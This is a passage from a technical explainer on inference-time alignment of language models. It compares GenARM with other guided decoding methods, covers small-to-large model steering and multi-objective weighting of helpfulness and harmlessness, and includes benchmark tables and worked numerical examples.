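| ARGS against DPO | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 26.9% |
| Transfer-Q against DPO | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 33.7% |
| CARDS against DPO | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% |

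GenARM was the only guided decoding method that performed about as well as DPO. It was also fast, taking 7.28 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 87.09 for CARDS and 130.53 for Transfer-Q. Transfer-Q is slow because it generates 10 continuations of 20 tokens for each of the 128 tokens, which adds 25,600 tokens. The time for CARDS depends more on how it is set up. In Rashid and colleagues' experiments with FaRMA, CARDS was faster than ARGS, but here it took 11 times as long as ARGS.

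The paper gives uncertainties of less than 0.6 points for these scores, which is too small to account for the choice of prompts. With 300 prompts, that choice alone gives each score a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the 51.4% against DPO is indistinguishable from a tie. The lead over CARDS is about two and a half standard errors, and the leads over ARGS and Transfer-Q are far too large to be due to chance.

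### Limits of the judge and the baselines

GPT-4 was told to rate harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, so a longer or more specific reply may score higher even if a person would not prefer it. The 128-token limit may also have cut off some replies mid-sentence, and GPT-4 was not told to ignore this. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared automatic benchmark rankings of 23 language models with rankings from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Every alignment benchmark tested agreed less with the human rankings than its developers had reported at release. The study ranked whole models, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 misjudged these pairs of replies.

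The baselines ran at their default settings. The default reward weight for ARGS is reasonable, since Khanov and colleagues chose it for the same dataset. DPO used a single value of β, so it is unclear how a tuned version would compare. The experiment measured win rates but not KL divergences, so GenARM's results could partly reflect a larger move away from the base model.

Best-of-N is missing from this test, although it beat ARGS and PARGS by a wide margin on HH-RLHF in Rashid and colleagues' experiments. Xu and colleagues included it only in a later experiment, where a 7-billion-parameter reward model guides base models with up to 70 billion parameters.

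### GenARM as a baseline in later papers

*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the HH-RLHF comparison with GPT-4o as the judge. GenARM scored 52.3% against DPO, 70.5% against ARGS, 70.0% against Transfer-Q and 58.4% against CARDS, all within 1.2 points of the original scores. Its loss rates against DPO and ARGS are even closer to the originals. GenARM lost 45.11% of comparisons with DPO in both papers, and its loss rate against ARGS was 26.45% in *LLMdoctor* and 26.44% in the original. A fresh sample of 300 prompts would normally produce differences of several points, even with the same judge. The results match too closely to come from two separate experiments, so the repeat adds little independent support.

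Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, found that GenARM did badly on a different task, in which Llama 3.1 8B translated passages of Chinese fiction of up to 1,024 tokens. The preference data contained 2,000 passages for each target language. For each passage, they used an automatic quality metric to choose the best and worst of three translations. The table gives a different automatic quality score, where higher is better.

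| Method | English | Russian | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| GenARM | 61.2 | 55.7 | 61.0 |
| ARGS | 64.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| DPO | 90.2 | 82.2 | 93.5 |
| Fine-tuning on good translations | 93.5 | 89.1 | 93.5 |

GenARM made the translations much worse. In English, the share of sentences without a counterpart in the other text rose from 10% to 35%, usually because the model had omitted or added something. DPO improved the English and German translations, so the preferences were useful. Wang and colleagues blame token-level guidance in general, because in a long text it becomes hard to tell which tokens deserve credit, and errors build up.

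The result shows that GenARM can fail badly on long outputs, but not that it always will. Raising π_r to the power of zero gives the unsteered model, which scored 84.4 in English. A score of 61.2 therefore means the steering was too strong for this reward model, and a search over exponents that included zero could have avoided the drop. It is unknown whether a weaker setting would have improved on the unsteered model. ARGS ran at a weight of 1.5, the same value that produced gibberish when Xu and colleagues used it for longer answers.

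In another speed test from the same paper, using long replies to HH-RLHF prompts, the unsteered model took 8 seconds, GenARM 16 and ARGS 363. GenARM ran on a faster graphics processor than the others because its two models needed more memory, so on equal hardware it would have taken more than twice as long as the unsteered model. In Xu and colleagues' test, by contrast, GenARM and ARGS took about the same time. Wang and colleagues' version of ARGS decodes the text again and passes it to a separate reward model.

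### Objections to the reward budget and the ceiling

Shen and colleagues criticise GenARM's training because the loss depends only on a response's total reward, which they call a "reward budget". The reward model has to spread this total over all the tokens, and it may give high rewards to neutral words such as "and" or "the" just to give the preferred response a higher total.

The uniqueness proof resolves this objection only for unlimited data. When the rewards of all complete responses are fixed, there is only one way to split them among tokens, so reward cannot be shifted onto neutral words. With a limited number of preference pairs, many splits fit the data equally well. Even then, a neutral word's reward affects sampling only when it differs from the rewards of the other candidates at the same prefix, and a high reward for "the" does no harm if it is the only sensible next word.

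LLMdoctor, an alternative to GenARM, finds the important tokens by prompting the base model once to be helpful and once to leave out critical information. A token gets a reward only if its log probability differs strongly between the two prompts. The reward is positive in preferred responses and negative in rejected ones. A small language model trained on these rewards then steers the base model through the same kind of product of token probabilities that GenARM uses. Because the sampling rules have the same form, comparing the two methods mainly tests their training. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLMdoctor's replies scored 62.1% against GenARM's.

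Shen and colleagues also measured how strongly each method favoured the next token of a preferred response over a plausible alternative. GenARM's signal started weak and grew stronger over the response, whereas LLMdoctor's was strong from the start. In another test, GenARM's replies were less diverse than ARGS's but more diverse than DPO's. If the product counts the base model twice, we would expect lower diversity.

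Their other objection is that the steered model can't outperform the reward model. They base this on a proof that as the exponent on π_r grows without bound, the sampler chooses only the tokens that π_r ranks highest. The limit is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow for moderate exponents. For example, if the base model gives three candidates probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, the reward model gives them 45%, 10% and 45%, and the first candidate is the right one, sampling from their product picks it 69% of the time, more often than either model alone. The theorem also applies to LLMdoctor, which uses the same kind of product.

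### Vision-language models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, extended GenARM to models that answer questions about images. These models often *hallucinate*, or describe things that are not in the image. The method, TITA, adds the image to the prompt and uses GenARM's loss. It also uses GenARM's sampling rule, with an exponent λ in place of 1/β, but always picks the most probable token. The paper's abstract describes the reward as a log ratio between the reward model and the base model, but the formulas use only the reward model's log probability.

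The preference data need no human labels. The base model first answers a question about the original image, and this answer becomes the rejected response. It then answers the same question for several altered versions of the image and combines those answers into one, which becomes the preferred response. The different versions are meant to bring out different details. In one example, the combined caption mentions a red traffic light and a billboard that the original caption missed. But the combined answer isn't guaranteed to be better, because it can also collect mistakes from several versions.

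The reward model, TinyLLaVA, has 1.5 billion parameters and steered LLaVA-1.5 models with 7 and 13 billion. Training it took 0.4 hours, compared with about 7 hours for two methods that fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. If the reward model and base model divide text into tokens differently, TITA converts the reward model's most probable tokens to text, splits the text with the base model's tokenizer, and transfers the probabilities. This is approximate because one token in the reward model's vocabulary can correspond to several in the base model's.

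Chen and colleagues report improvements of 8.6% on MMVet, a test of general visual ability, and 6.7% on POPE, a set of questions about whether particular objects are in an image. They found similar gains on two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and DeepSeek-VL2. POPE has known correct answers, so its result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, unlike the HH-RLHF win rates. But its answers are yes or no, so errors can't build up as they may have in the long translations.

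## Using a small reward model to guide a larger base model

GenARM's reward model is trained without any base model, so it can be much smaller than the model it later steers. Steering a larger base model with a small reward model is called *weak-to-strong guidance*. A reward model with 7 billion parameters (7B) roughly doubles the computation per token for a 7B base model, but adds only about 10% for a 70B one, without fine-tuning the 70B model.

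### The Tulu 2 experiment

Xu and colleagues tested this on Tulu 2, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 2 and released in 2023. Each of its three sizes (7B, 13B and 70B) has a version fine-tuned on example answers and a second version made by training the first with DPO on the UltraFeedback preferences. They used the first version as the base model and the second to show what DPO training achieves at that size.

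Xu and colleagues built the GenARM reward model by training Tulu2-7B on UltraFeedback for three epochs, and used it to guide all three base models. For ARGS and best-of-16, they trained an ordinary 7B reward model on the same data.

Each method generated responses to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judge compares each response with an opponent's. The benchmark reports a raw win rate, calculated directly from the judgements, and a length-controlled win rate. Judges tend to favour longer responses, so the length-controlled rate uses a regression to estimate the win rate if both responses were equally long.

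Against Tulu2-7B, GenARM did better than ARGS and best-of-16 at every size. It also did better than DPO at 7B and nearly matched it at 13B. At 70B, it recovered more than 70% of the gap between the base model and the DPO model on both measures. Both 70B models were quantised, meaning their weights were stored at lower precision to save memory.

### Why the opponent changes the result

Xu and colleagues then compared the same responses with GPT-4's, and also with one another.

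| Opponent | Gap recovered at 70B, raw | Gap recovered at 70B, length-controlled | GenARM or best-of-16, raw | GenARM or best-of-16, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-7B | over 70% | over 70% | GenARM | GenARM |
| GPT-4 | about 50% | over 60% | GenARM | Best-of-16 |
| Each other | – | – | GenARM | GenARM |

The share of the win-rate gap between the base model and the DPO model that steering recovers can change with the opponent, even if the quality of the responses doesn't, because win rates flatten out near 0% and 100%. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge, and the base model has a quality of 1, the steered model 2 and the DPO model 2.5. Against an opponent with a quality of 0, they win 73.1%, 88.1% and 92.4% of comparisons, so steering recovers 78% of the gap. Against an opponent with a quality of 4, they win 4.7%, 11.9% and 18.2%, so steering recovers only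 53%. On the quality scale, the share is 67%.

Flattening can't reverse the order of two methods, because in the Bradley-Terry model the better method wins more often against any opponent. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal between GenARM and best-of-16 to the length correction. Best-of-16 wrote much shorter responses than GPT-4, which raised its length-controlled win rate enough to pass even the 70B DPO model. Tulu2-7B's responses are also much shorter than GPT-4's, so the correction helped best-of-16 less against that opponent.

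The direct comparisons are better evidence of which method the judge prefers. In them, GenARM beat best-of-16 on both measures at every size. It also beat DPO at 7B and 13B and lost narrowly at 70B. Best-of-16 also takes much more compute.

### Subtracting an untuned small model

The gap at 70B may remain because log π_r still reflects the 7B model's general language patterns, which training on a limited preference dataset probably doesn't remove.

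Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use two small models instead, one tuned and one untuned. Their method, *emulated fine-tuning*, samples from

π(v|s) ∝ π_large(v|s) · π_tuned(v|s) / π_untuned(v|s)

This is the next-token rule at β = 1 with log(π_tuned/π_untuned) as the token-level reward. Anything the two small models share cancels in the ratio, leaving only what tuning changed. Like GenARM's rule, this rule only approximates the corresponding distribution over complete responses.

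Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the idea by asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The large base model favours the right city but may give the year instead. The small tuned model reliably answers with a place, but often the wrong one. The following table uses invented probabilities for this situation.

| Next token | Large base | Small untuned | Small tuned | Large × tuned | Large × tuned / untuned |
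|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (correct) | 60% | 20% | 24% | 49% | 72% |
| A wrong city | 20% | 60% | 72% | 49% | 24% |
| 1955 | 20% | 20% | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Tuning multiplied the small model's probability for each city by 1.2 and its probability for the year by 0.2. Emulated fine-tuning multiplies the large model's probabilities by only these factors, so Paris stays three times as likely as the wrong city. GenARM at β = 1 instead multiplies them by the tuned small model's probabilities. This also suppresses the year, but the small model gives the wrong city three times the probability of Paris, so the two cities end up equally likely.

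The subtraction requires running two small models at every token, and errors in two tiny probabilities can make their ratio very large. Mitchell and colleagues tested a safeguard that kept the small tuned model's own probabilities for unlikely tokens. There were 0.300 factual errors per prompt without the safeguard and between 0.289 and 0.352 with it, depending on the cut-off, so extreme ratios don't seem to have been a serious problem.

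The small tuned model can propose several tokens at a time, which the other two models then check in parallel. This did not change the output, and it made sampling up to about 2.5 times as fast because the small tuned model and the full combination choose the same token in most cases.

Xu and colleagues cite emulated fine-tuning but do not include it as a baseline. The comparison would have needed no extra training, because Tulu2-7B and its DPO version could have served as the two small models. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the gap at 70B comes from the small model's own token preferences.

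### How well the subtraction worked on older models

Mitchell and colleagues tested three model families from 2023 (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon), with base models of up to 180 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness and factual accuracy of responses to everyday requests and to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Steering the large model closed nearly 70% of the accuracy gap between the small tuned model and the large tuned model, but improved helpfulness less.

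The reverse combination, which applied a large model's tuning to a small base model, improved helpfulness more. A small guide may therefore limit helpfulness more than accuracy. The accuracy ratings are uncertain, though, because GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether a response contained an error. In 30 disagreements that the researchers checked carefully, GPT-4 was right 77% of the time.

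*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) applied the same formula to logits and called it *proxy-tuning*. The paper used the difference between the logits of Llama 2 7B Chat and the untuned 7B model to steer the untuned 70B model. The table shows percentages, and lower is better for toxicity.

| Test | 7B Chat alone | 70B untuned | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
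| Instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Truthfulness, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| Truthfulness, free answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Toxic outputs | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models. This figure is not directly comparable to GenARM's 70%, because Xu and colleagues steered a model that had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the untuned Llama 2 often failed to address the question at all.

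7B Chat alone also achieves much of the 88%. In mathematics, proxy-tuning raised the 70B model's accuracy from 9.6% to 32.0%, but 7B Chat already scored 23.0%. Proxy-tuning captured only 31% of the further improvement that 70B Chat offers over 7B Chat. A large base model adds little if the small model has already specialised in the task. On two programming tests with a 7B code model as the guide, the steered 70B model scored 70.7% and 50.6%, while the guide alone scored 68.9% and 53.6%.

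### Matching the vocabularies

Adding the models' scores token by token requires a shared vocabulary: token 500, for example, has to stand for the same piece of text in each model. The models need not belong to the same family, as Liu and colleagues point out. The Tulu 2 models share a vocabulary because they all use Llama 2's.

TITA avoids this requirement for vision-language models by transferring probabilities through the text itself. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) instead converts each model's predictions into probabilities over the 256 possible values of the next byte. This allowed a tuned and an untuned version of OLMo2-1B to steer Llama 3.1 8B, although the two model families split text into tokens differently. The steered model consistently outperformed both the untuned 8B model and the tuned 1B model.

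Liu and colleagues had limited access to GPT-3.5's output when they tried to steer it. The interface returned log probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and could not continue a partial response, so they could only adjust the model's choice among four answer letters. With a guide trained on recent news articles, accuracy on questions about current events rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

### Rewards for another model's prefixes

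Even with a shared vocabulary, the token-level rewards must rank candidate tokens sensibly after prefixes that the larger model generated. These prefixes may contain facts or reasoning that are rare in the reward model's training data. If GenARM's reward model assigns a low probability to a correct next step, it penalises that step. In emulated fine-tuning, this penalty cancels to the extent that the tuned and untuned models both assign the step a low probability.

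Controlled Decoding's scorer predicts the reward a response will get if the original base model finishes it, but a larger model might recover from a bad beginning that the original model would not. The scorer can still be useful if it ranks the candidates in roughly the right order.

Mudgal and colleagues trained a CD-Q scorer for PaLM 2-XXS and used it on larger models without retraining it. The scorer steered PaLM 2-S towards longer replies and PaLM 2-XS towards helpful and harmless ones, and in both cases it performed about as well as best-of-K at equal KL divergence. The transfer caused no obvious loss, since neither form of Controlled Decoding had matched best-of-K for helpfulness and harmlessness on the original base model. But all the models came from one family, so their prefixes and continuations are probably more alike than those of unrelated models.

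### Tests on newer models

*TARo* (2026) includes a less favourable test of GenARM, in which a 0.5B reward model steered Qwen 2.5 3B. The reward model had trained on pairs of correct and incorrect steps in mathematical solutions. Steering lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 60.8% to 56.4%, and lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval's general instructions from 33.6% to 18.9%. The reward model alone scored 24.2% on MATH500 and 4.5% on AlpacaEval, so the steered model scored between the reward model and the unsteered base model on both tests.

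The same experiment with an 8B guide and Llama 3.1 8B gave mixed results. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 32.0% to 49.2%, slightly above the guide's own 47.2%, but the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Adding log π_r seems to have carried over both the guide's strength in mathematics and its weakness on general instructions, where it scored 2.8%.

These tests also control for the sharpening that complicates GenARM's original results. The steered model averaged the two models' logits and sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which gives the same distribution as GenARM's product at β = 1. The unsteered model also ran at 0.5, so sharpening alone can't explain the differences.

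A fixed weight of one half may have been too strong for such a weak guide. This would fit a finding in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), whose method steers only some tokens. When the guide was much smaller than the base model, the best results often came from steering a smaller share of tokens than usual.

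## Adding several reward models: helpfulness and harmlessness in GenARM

The 8B guide that made Llama 3.1 better at mathematics also made it worse at following general instructions, and users can't adjust that balance with a single reward model. With a separate reward model for each quality, they can choose how much weight to give each one. The two qualities are usually helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when a prompt asks for help with something harmful.

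### The weighted objective and its next-token rule

Let r₁ … r_k be response-level rewards for k qualities, with weights α₁ … α_k that are zero or positive. Xu and colleagues replace the single reward in the standard objective with a weighted sum:

α₁ E_π[r₁(x, y)] + … + α_k E_π[r_k(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

A weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward, so the closed-form solution still applies:

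π*(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) exp(Σ_i α_i r_i(x, y)/β)

GenARM trains a separate autoregressive reward model π_i on the preference labels for each quality. Substituting r_i = log π_i turns the exponential into a product of powers. Applied one token at a time, this gives

π(v|s) ∝ π_base(v|s) · Π_i π_i(v|s)^(α_i/β)

The weights α_i and β affect the output only through the exponents α_i/β, so doubling every weight is the same as halving β. The ratio between the exponents sets the balance between the qualities, and their overall size sets how strongly the output is steered. Changing the exponents requires no training, but every reward model with a non-zero exponent has to run at every token. As with one reward model, the rule omits the lookahead term, so it only approximates π*.

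### One step with three tokens

Suppose a prompt asks for something risky and the response can begin with "Sure", "Perhaps" or "Sorry". The table shows the three models' probabilities for each word, then the combined probabilities for different exponents on the helpfulness and harmlessness models.

| Distribution | Sure | Perhaps | Sorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Helpfulness model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
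| Harmlessness model | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Exponents 1 and 0 | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Exponents 1 and 1 | 43% | 39% | 17% |
| Exponents 1 and 2 | 16% | 44% | 39% |

With exponents of 1 and 1, the products are 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.030 for "Sure", 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 for "Perhaps" and 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.012 for "Sorry". Dividing each product by their sum, 0.069, gives the probabilities in the fifth row. With exponents of 1 and 2, "Perhaps" becomes the most likely token, although none of the three models gives it the highest probability.

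The fourth row shows the sharpening discussed earlier. The helpfulness model gives "Sure" a lower probability than the base model does, yet multiplying the two distributions raises it from 60% to 73%.

As with a single reward model, multiplication lets any one model nearly rule out a token. If the harmlessness model gave "Sure" 0.1%, "Perhaps" 39.9% and "Sorry" 60%, the rule with exponents of 1 and 1 would give "Sure" a probability of only 0.6%. Averaging the three distributions would give it 37%. One model cannot make a token likely as easily, because a log probability has no lower limit but cannot rise above zero. Nearly ruling out a token is useful when it starts a dangerous answer, but one model's mistake can also nearly rule out a good token.

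### Which trade-offs the weights can reach

A distribution over responses is *efficient*, or Pareto-optimal, if no other distribution improves one of the expected rewards or the KL divergence without worsening another. In the exact problem, weighted sums can reach every efficient trade-off.

To see why, suppose we flip a fair coin to choose which of two distributions over complete responses to sample from. Expected reward is linear in the distribution, so the mixture's expected reward under each reward model is the average of the two distributions' expected rewards. The KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's divergence is at most the average. The mixture therefore does at least as well as the midpoint between the two results, so the boundary of what is achievable never curves inward. Each point on such a boundary maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards and the KL penalty.

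For any weights and any β > 0, the maximiser is unique. Every efficient trade-off is therefore the response-level optimum for some weights, except in limiting cases where β goes to zero.

The guarantee does not apply to the next-token rule, because the rule generally doesn't sample from the response-level optimum. In the earlier two-step example, the optimum at β = 1 starts with token a in 35% of responses. The base model gives a and b equal probability at the start and the reward model ranks a higher, so the rule starts with a more than half the time at any positive weight. No setting of the weight reaches the optimum. The example uses one reward, which is the special case of several rewards where all the other weights are zero.

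Methods that select the highest-scoring candidate from a short list have a different limitation. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Swiss-Knife* that weights can select any candidate on the convex hull of the efficient candidates, but a good compromise can lie inside the hull. Suppose three candidate blocks have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With weights that sum to one, the compromise always scores 0.4 and at least one of the extremes scores 0.5 or more, so weighted selection never picks the compromise, even though it is efficient among the three.

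Choosing between the extremes at random would average 0.5 on both qualities. That beats the compromise on average, but each response would still be either unhelpful or harmful. The guarantee for the exact problem also concerns averages, so an efficient distribution doesn't have to produce balanced responses.

### Adding scores that were trained separately

Rewards for complete responses can be added without error, but scores for unfinished responses often can't. The expected values that Controlled Decoding uses are an exception. If W₁ and W₂ are the expected values of two rewards at a prefix, and the rewards are added with weights α₁ and α₂, the expected value of the sum is exactly α₁W₁ + α₂W₂. Adding the outputs of two perfectly trained scorers with these weights therefore gives a perfect score for the combined reward.

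Soft values do not add up in this way. With β = 1 and both weights equal to 1, an example needs only two prefixes, each with two equally likely endings.

| Rewards of the two endings | Sum of expected values | Sum of separate soft values | Soft value of the summed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 2 | 2.87 | 2.00 |
| (2, 2) or (0, 0) | 2 | 2.87 | 3.33 |

The response can satisfy only one of the two objectives after the first prefix, but it can satisfy both after the second. Each reward on its own is 2 half the time after either prefix, so soft values computed separately for each reward can't distinguish the prefixes, although the exact sampler would favor the second. Expected values can't distinguish them either, a flaw Controlled Decoding already has with a single reward.

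GenARM's token-level rewards have the same problem. The log probability of a token under π_i reflects all the ways to finish the response, but only as judged by reward i. The product of two such models doesn't indicate whether continuations that score well on one reward also score well on the other.

In a dialogue experiment, Mudgal and colleagues added the expected values from two scorers, one for helpfulness and harmlessness and one for response length. They used blockwise selection and CD-FUDGE's training method. Steering by the first scorer alone made responses longer. Giving length a negative weight kept responses at about their original length but lowered the win rate for helpfulness and harmlessness.

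This shows that the weights can be adjusted during generation, but not whether the extra length made the responses more helpful. It may have, or the reward model and the judge may simply have favoured longer responses. In either case, holding the length constant would lower the win rate.

### What the weights measure

Karmakar and colleagues show that a reward's influence on the ranking of candidates is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. A weight of 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness therefore makes helpfulness twice as influential only if the two sets of scores have the same standard deviation. If the standard deviation of the harmlessness scores is ten times larger, equal weights give harmlessness ten times the influence.

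Karmakar and colleagues also argue that preference training leaves the scale of a reward undetermined, which is too strong for the Bradley-Terry loss, where a reward lead of 1 means a predicted preference of 73%. But this scale reflects how consistently annotators choose, not how much users care about the quality being judged. If annotators prefer the safer of two responses 90% of the time and the more helpful one 65% of the time, the fitted reward differences are 2.2 and 0.62. At equal weights, harmlessness then has about 3.5 times as much influence as helpfulness, even if users care equally about both.

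GenARM introduces a further scale factor, β_r, so an exponent of e corresponds to a weight of e/β_r on the fitted reward β_r log π_i. Xu and colleagues used a β_r of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. In their experiment, they varied the exponents along the line

helpfulness exponent + 0.2 × harmlessness exponent = 1

The first three rows of the table lie on this line, and the last row shows exponents of 1 for comparison.

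| Helpfulness exponent | Harmlessness exponent | Weight on fitted helpfulness | Weight on fitted harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 250 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 100 |

Exponents of 1 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness therefore give the fitted rewards weights of 2 and 500. With equal exponents, the fitted harmlessness reward has 50 times the weight of the fitted helpfulness reward.

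The actual difference in influence is probably smaller, because the conversion assumes that training reached its target. At β_r = 0.01, the log probabilities of two responses must differ by 100 to give a predicted preference of 73%, compared with 2 at β_r = 0.5. One pass over the data with LoRA may not have moved the harmlessness model that far. Measuring how much each model's log probabilities vary between candidate tokens would give a better estimate of their influence than either the exponents or β_r.

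Moving along the line also changes how much the product sharpens the output. If both reward models still resemble the base model, the product is roughly proportional to the base model's probability squared at the helpfulness end and to its sixth power at the harmlessness end. If three candidates have base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the top one would get 78% at the helpfulness end and 98% at the harmlessness end. Part of the difference between the ends may therefore come from sharper sampling rather than a different preference.

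Karmakar and colleagues make the weights comparable by normalising each reward's scores. They subtract the mean over the current candidates and divide by the standard deviation, so every reward has the same spread before the weights apply. However, this discards information about how much the candidates differ. Harmlessness scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 become almost the same numbers as scores of 0, 5 and 10. When all the candidates at a step are equally safe, the normalised harmlessness reward may be mostly noise and still have its full influence.

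Their complete system scored 0.797 on a measure of balance between helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 0.750 for the best of five other decoding methods. It also used a tournament of pairwise comparisons instead of the usual choice of the highest score, so this result alone doesn't show how much normalisation helped.

### The experiment with Alpaca

Xu and colleagues tested combining rewards on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset in which each pair of responses has one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The base model was Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model from 2023. They trained a separate autoregressive reward model on each set of labels.

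One baseline was *rewarded soups*, a method from 2023 that fine-tunes a separate copy of the language model for each quality and takes a weighted average of their parameters. With two copies, the combined model has parameters w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the copies and w₁ + w₂ = 1. Running it takes no more compute than running a single model, and a user can change the balance without further training. Xu and colleagues trained the two copies with DPO.

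The other baseline, *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, takes a weighted sum of the rewards and then trains the language model on it with PPO. This optimises the combined objective directly, but each new set of reward weights requires another training run.

GPT-4 compared each method's responses to 500 prompts with the unsteered model's. It judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, with instructions to ignore one when judging the other. GenARM achieved better trade-offs between the two than rewarded soups and performed about as well as multi-objective reinforcement learning.

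Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately makes the conflict between them sharper than it would be for most users. When judging helpfulness, GPT-4 was told to rate useful answers to harmful requests highly and to prefer them to refusals. On such prompts, a method can do well on both measures only by saying something useful that isn't dangerous. In one published example, a user asks how to post tweets that seem to come from the president. The DPO model trained for helpfulness explains how, and the one trained for harmlessness refuses. GenARM, with equal exponents, warns against impersonation and suggests using a parody account.

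The match with reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because the methods used different reward models. GenARM used reward models trained on the 10,000 pairs in the dataset, while the reinforcement learning runs used existing ones from another project. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of decoding from the effect of reward model quality.

In a second test, Xu and colleagues used the same two 7B reward models to steer a quantised version of Alpaca-65B. They report that the steering worked for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They had no baselines at this size because training the 65B model was too expensive, so the test doesn't show how much using small reward models reduces GenARM's performance.

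### Decoding from several aligned models

Models that have already been fine-tuned for different qualities can also be combined during generation. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, call their version *multi-objective decoding*, or MOD. Suppose each model has reached the optimum for its own reward, starting from the same reference model:

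π_i(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r_i(x, y)/β)

Raise each distribution to the power w_i, with weights that sum to one, and multiply them:

Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(Σ_i w_i r_i(x, y)/β)

This is the optimum for the weighted reward. Each tuned model's probability already includes the reference model's probability as a factor, and because the weights sum to one, the product includes that factor exactly once. The training target for GenARM's reward models excludes the reference model, so GenARM's rule multiplies by the base model's probability separately.

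MOD applies the product one token at a time and picks the token with the highest result, which is the same as averaging the models' log probabilities. The derivation holds for complete responses, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may degrade the output. They also prove a bound for imperfect models, which again applies only to the distribution over complete responses. If every model's log probability for every response is within L of its optimum, the whole objective falls by at most 2e^C · L, where C bounds how far the models have moved from the reference in KL divergence. The factor 2e^C is about 5 at C = 1 and almost 300 at C = 5, so the bound is useful only for models that have stayed close to the reference.

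An unexpected benefit of the KL penalty is that it helps the combined models find a compromise between two rewards. Suppose one response scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, another scores the reverse, a third scores 0.5 on both, and a fourth scores 0 on both. With equal weights, the third response is best. Without a penalty, each model puts all its probability on the response that scores highest on its reward, so the third and fourth responses both get zero probability from both models. With a KL penalty, both models give the third response more probability relative to the reference than the fourth, so their product can recover the compromise.

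Rewarded soups has no comparable guarantee. Shi and colleagues prove that averaging parameters can miss the optimum under a KL penalty. They also point out that reversing the sign of two matrices in an attention layer leaves the model's output unchanged, because the signs cancel when the matrices are multiplied. Averaging such a model with the original would reduce both matrices to zero. The example helps explain why the guarantee is missing, but it is a weaker guide to typical results, because two copies fine-tuned from the same starting point are unlikely to differ this much.

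In experiments with Llama 2 7B, MOD generally beat rewarded soups, improving the overall reward by 12.8% when weighting helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equally. It did at least as well as multi-objective reinforcement learning on most summarisation trade-offs, but did worse when balancing harmlessness against humour.

MOD requires the models to share a vocabulary but not an architecture. To show this, Shi and colleagues combined a 7B model trained for programming with two 13B models, one tuned on HH-RLHF and one on UltraFeedback. The derivation assumes a common reference model, which these three models don't have. The table gives scores as percentages, and lower is better for toxicity.

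| Model, or weights in the order listed | Reasoning | Mathematics | Programming | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming model, 7B | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| HH-RLHF model, 13B | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| UltraFeedback model, 13B | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.6 |

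All three combinations reasoned better than any single model, and the last one was also the best at programming. But the combination with nearly equal weights was worse at programming than every model in it. A combination can perform better or worse than all of its models, so a user who wants a particular balance has to test the weights.

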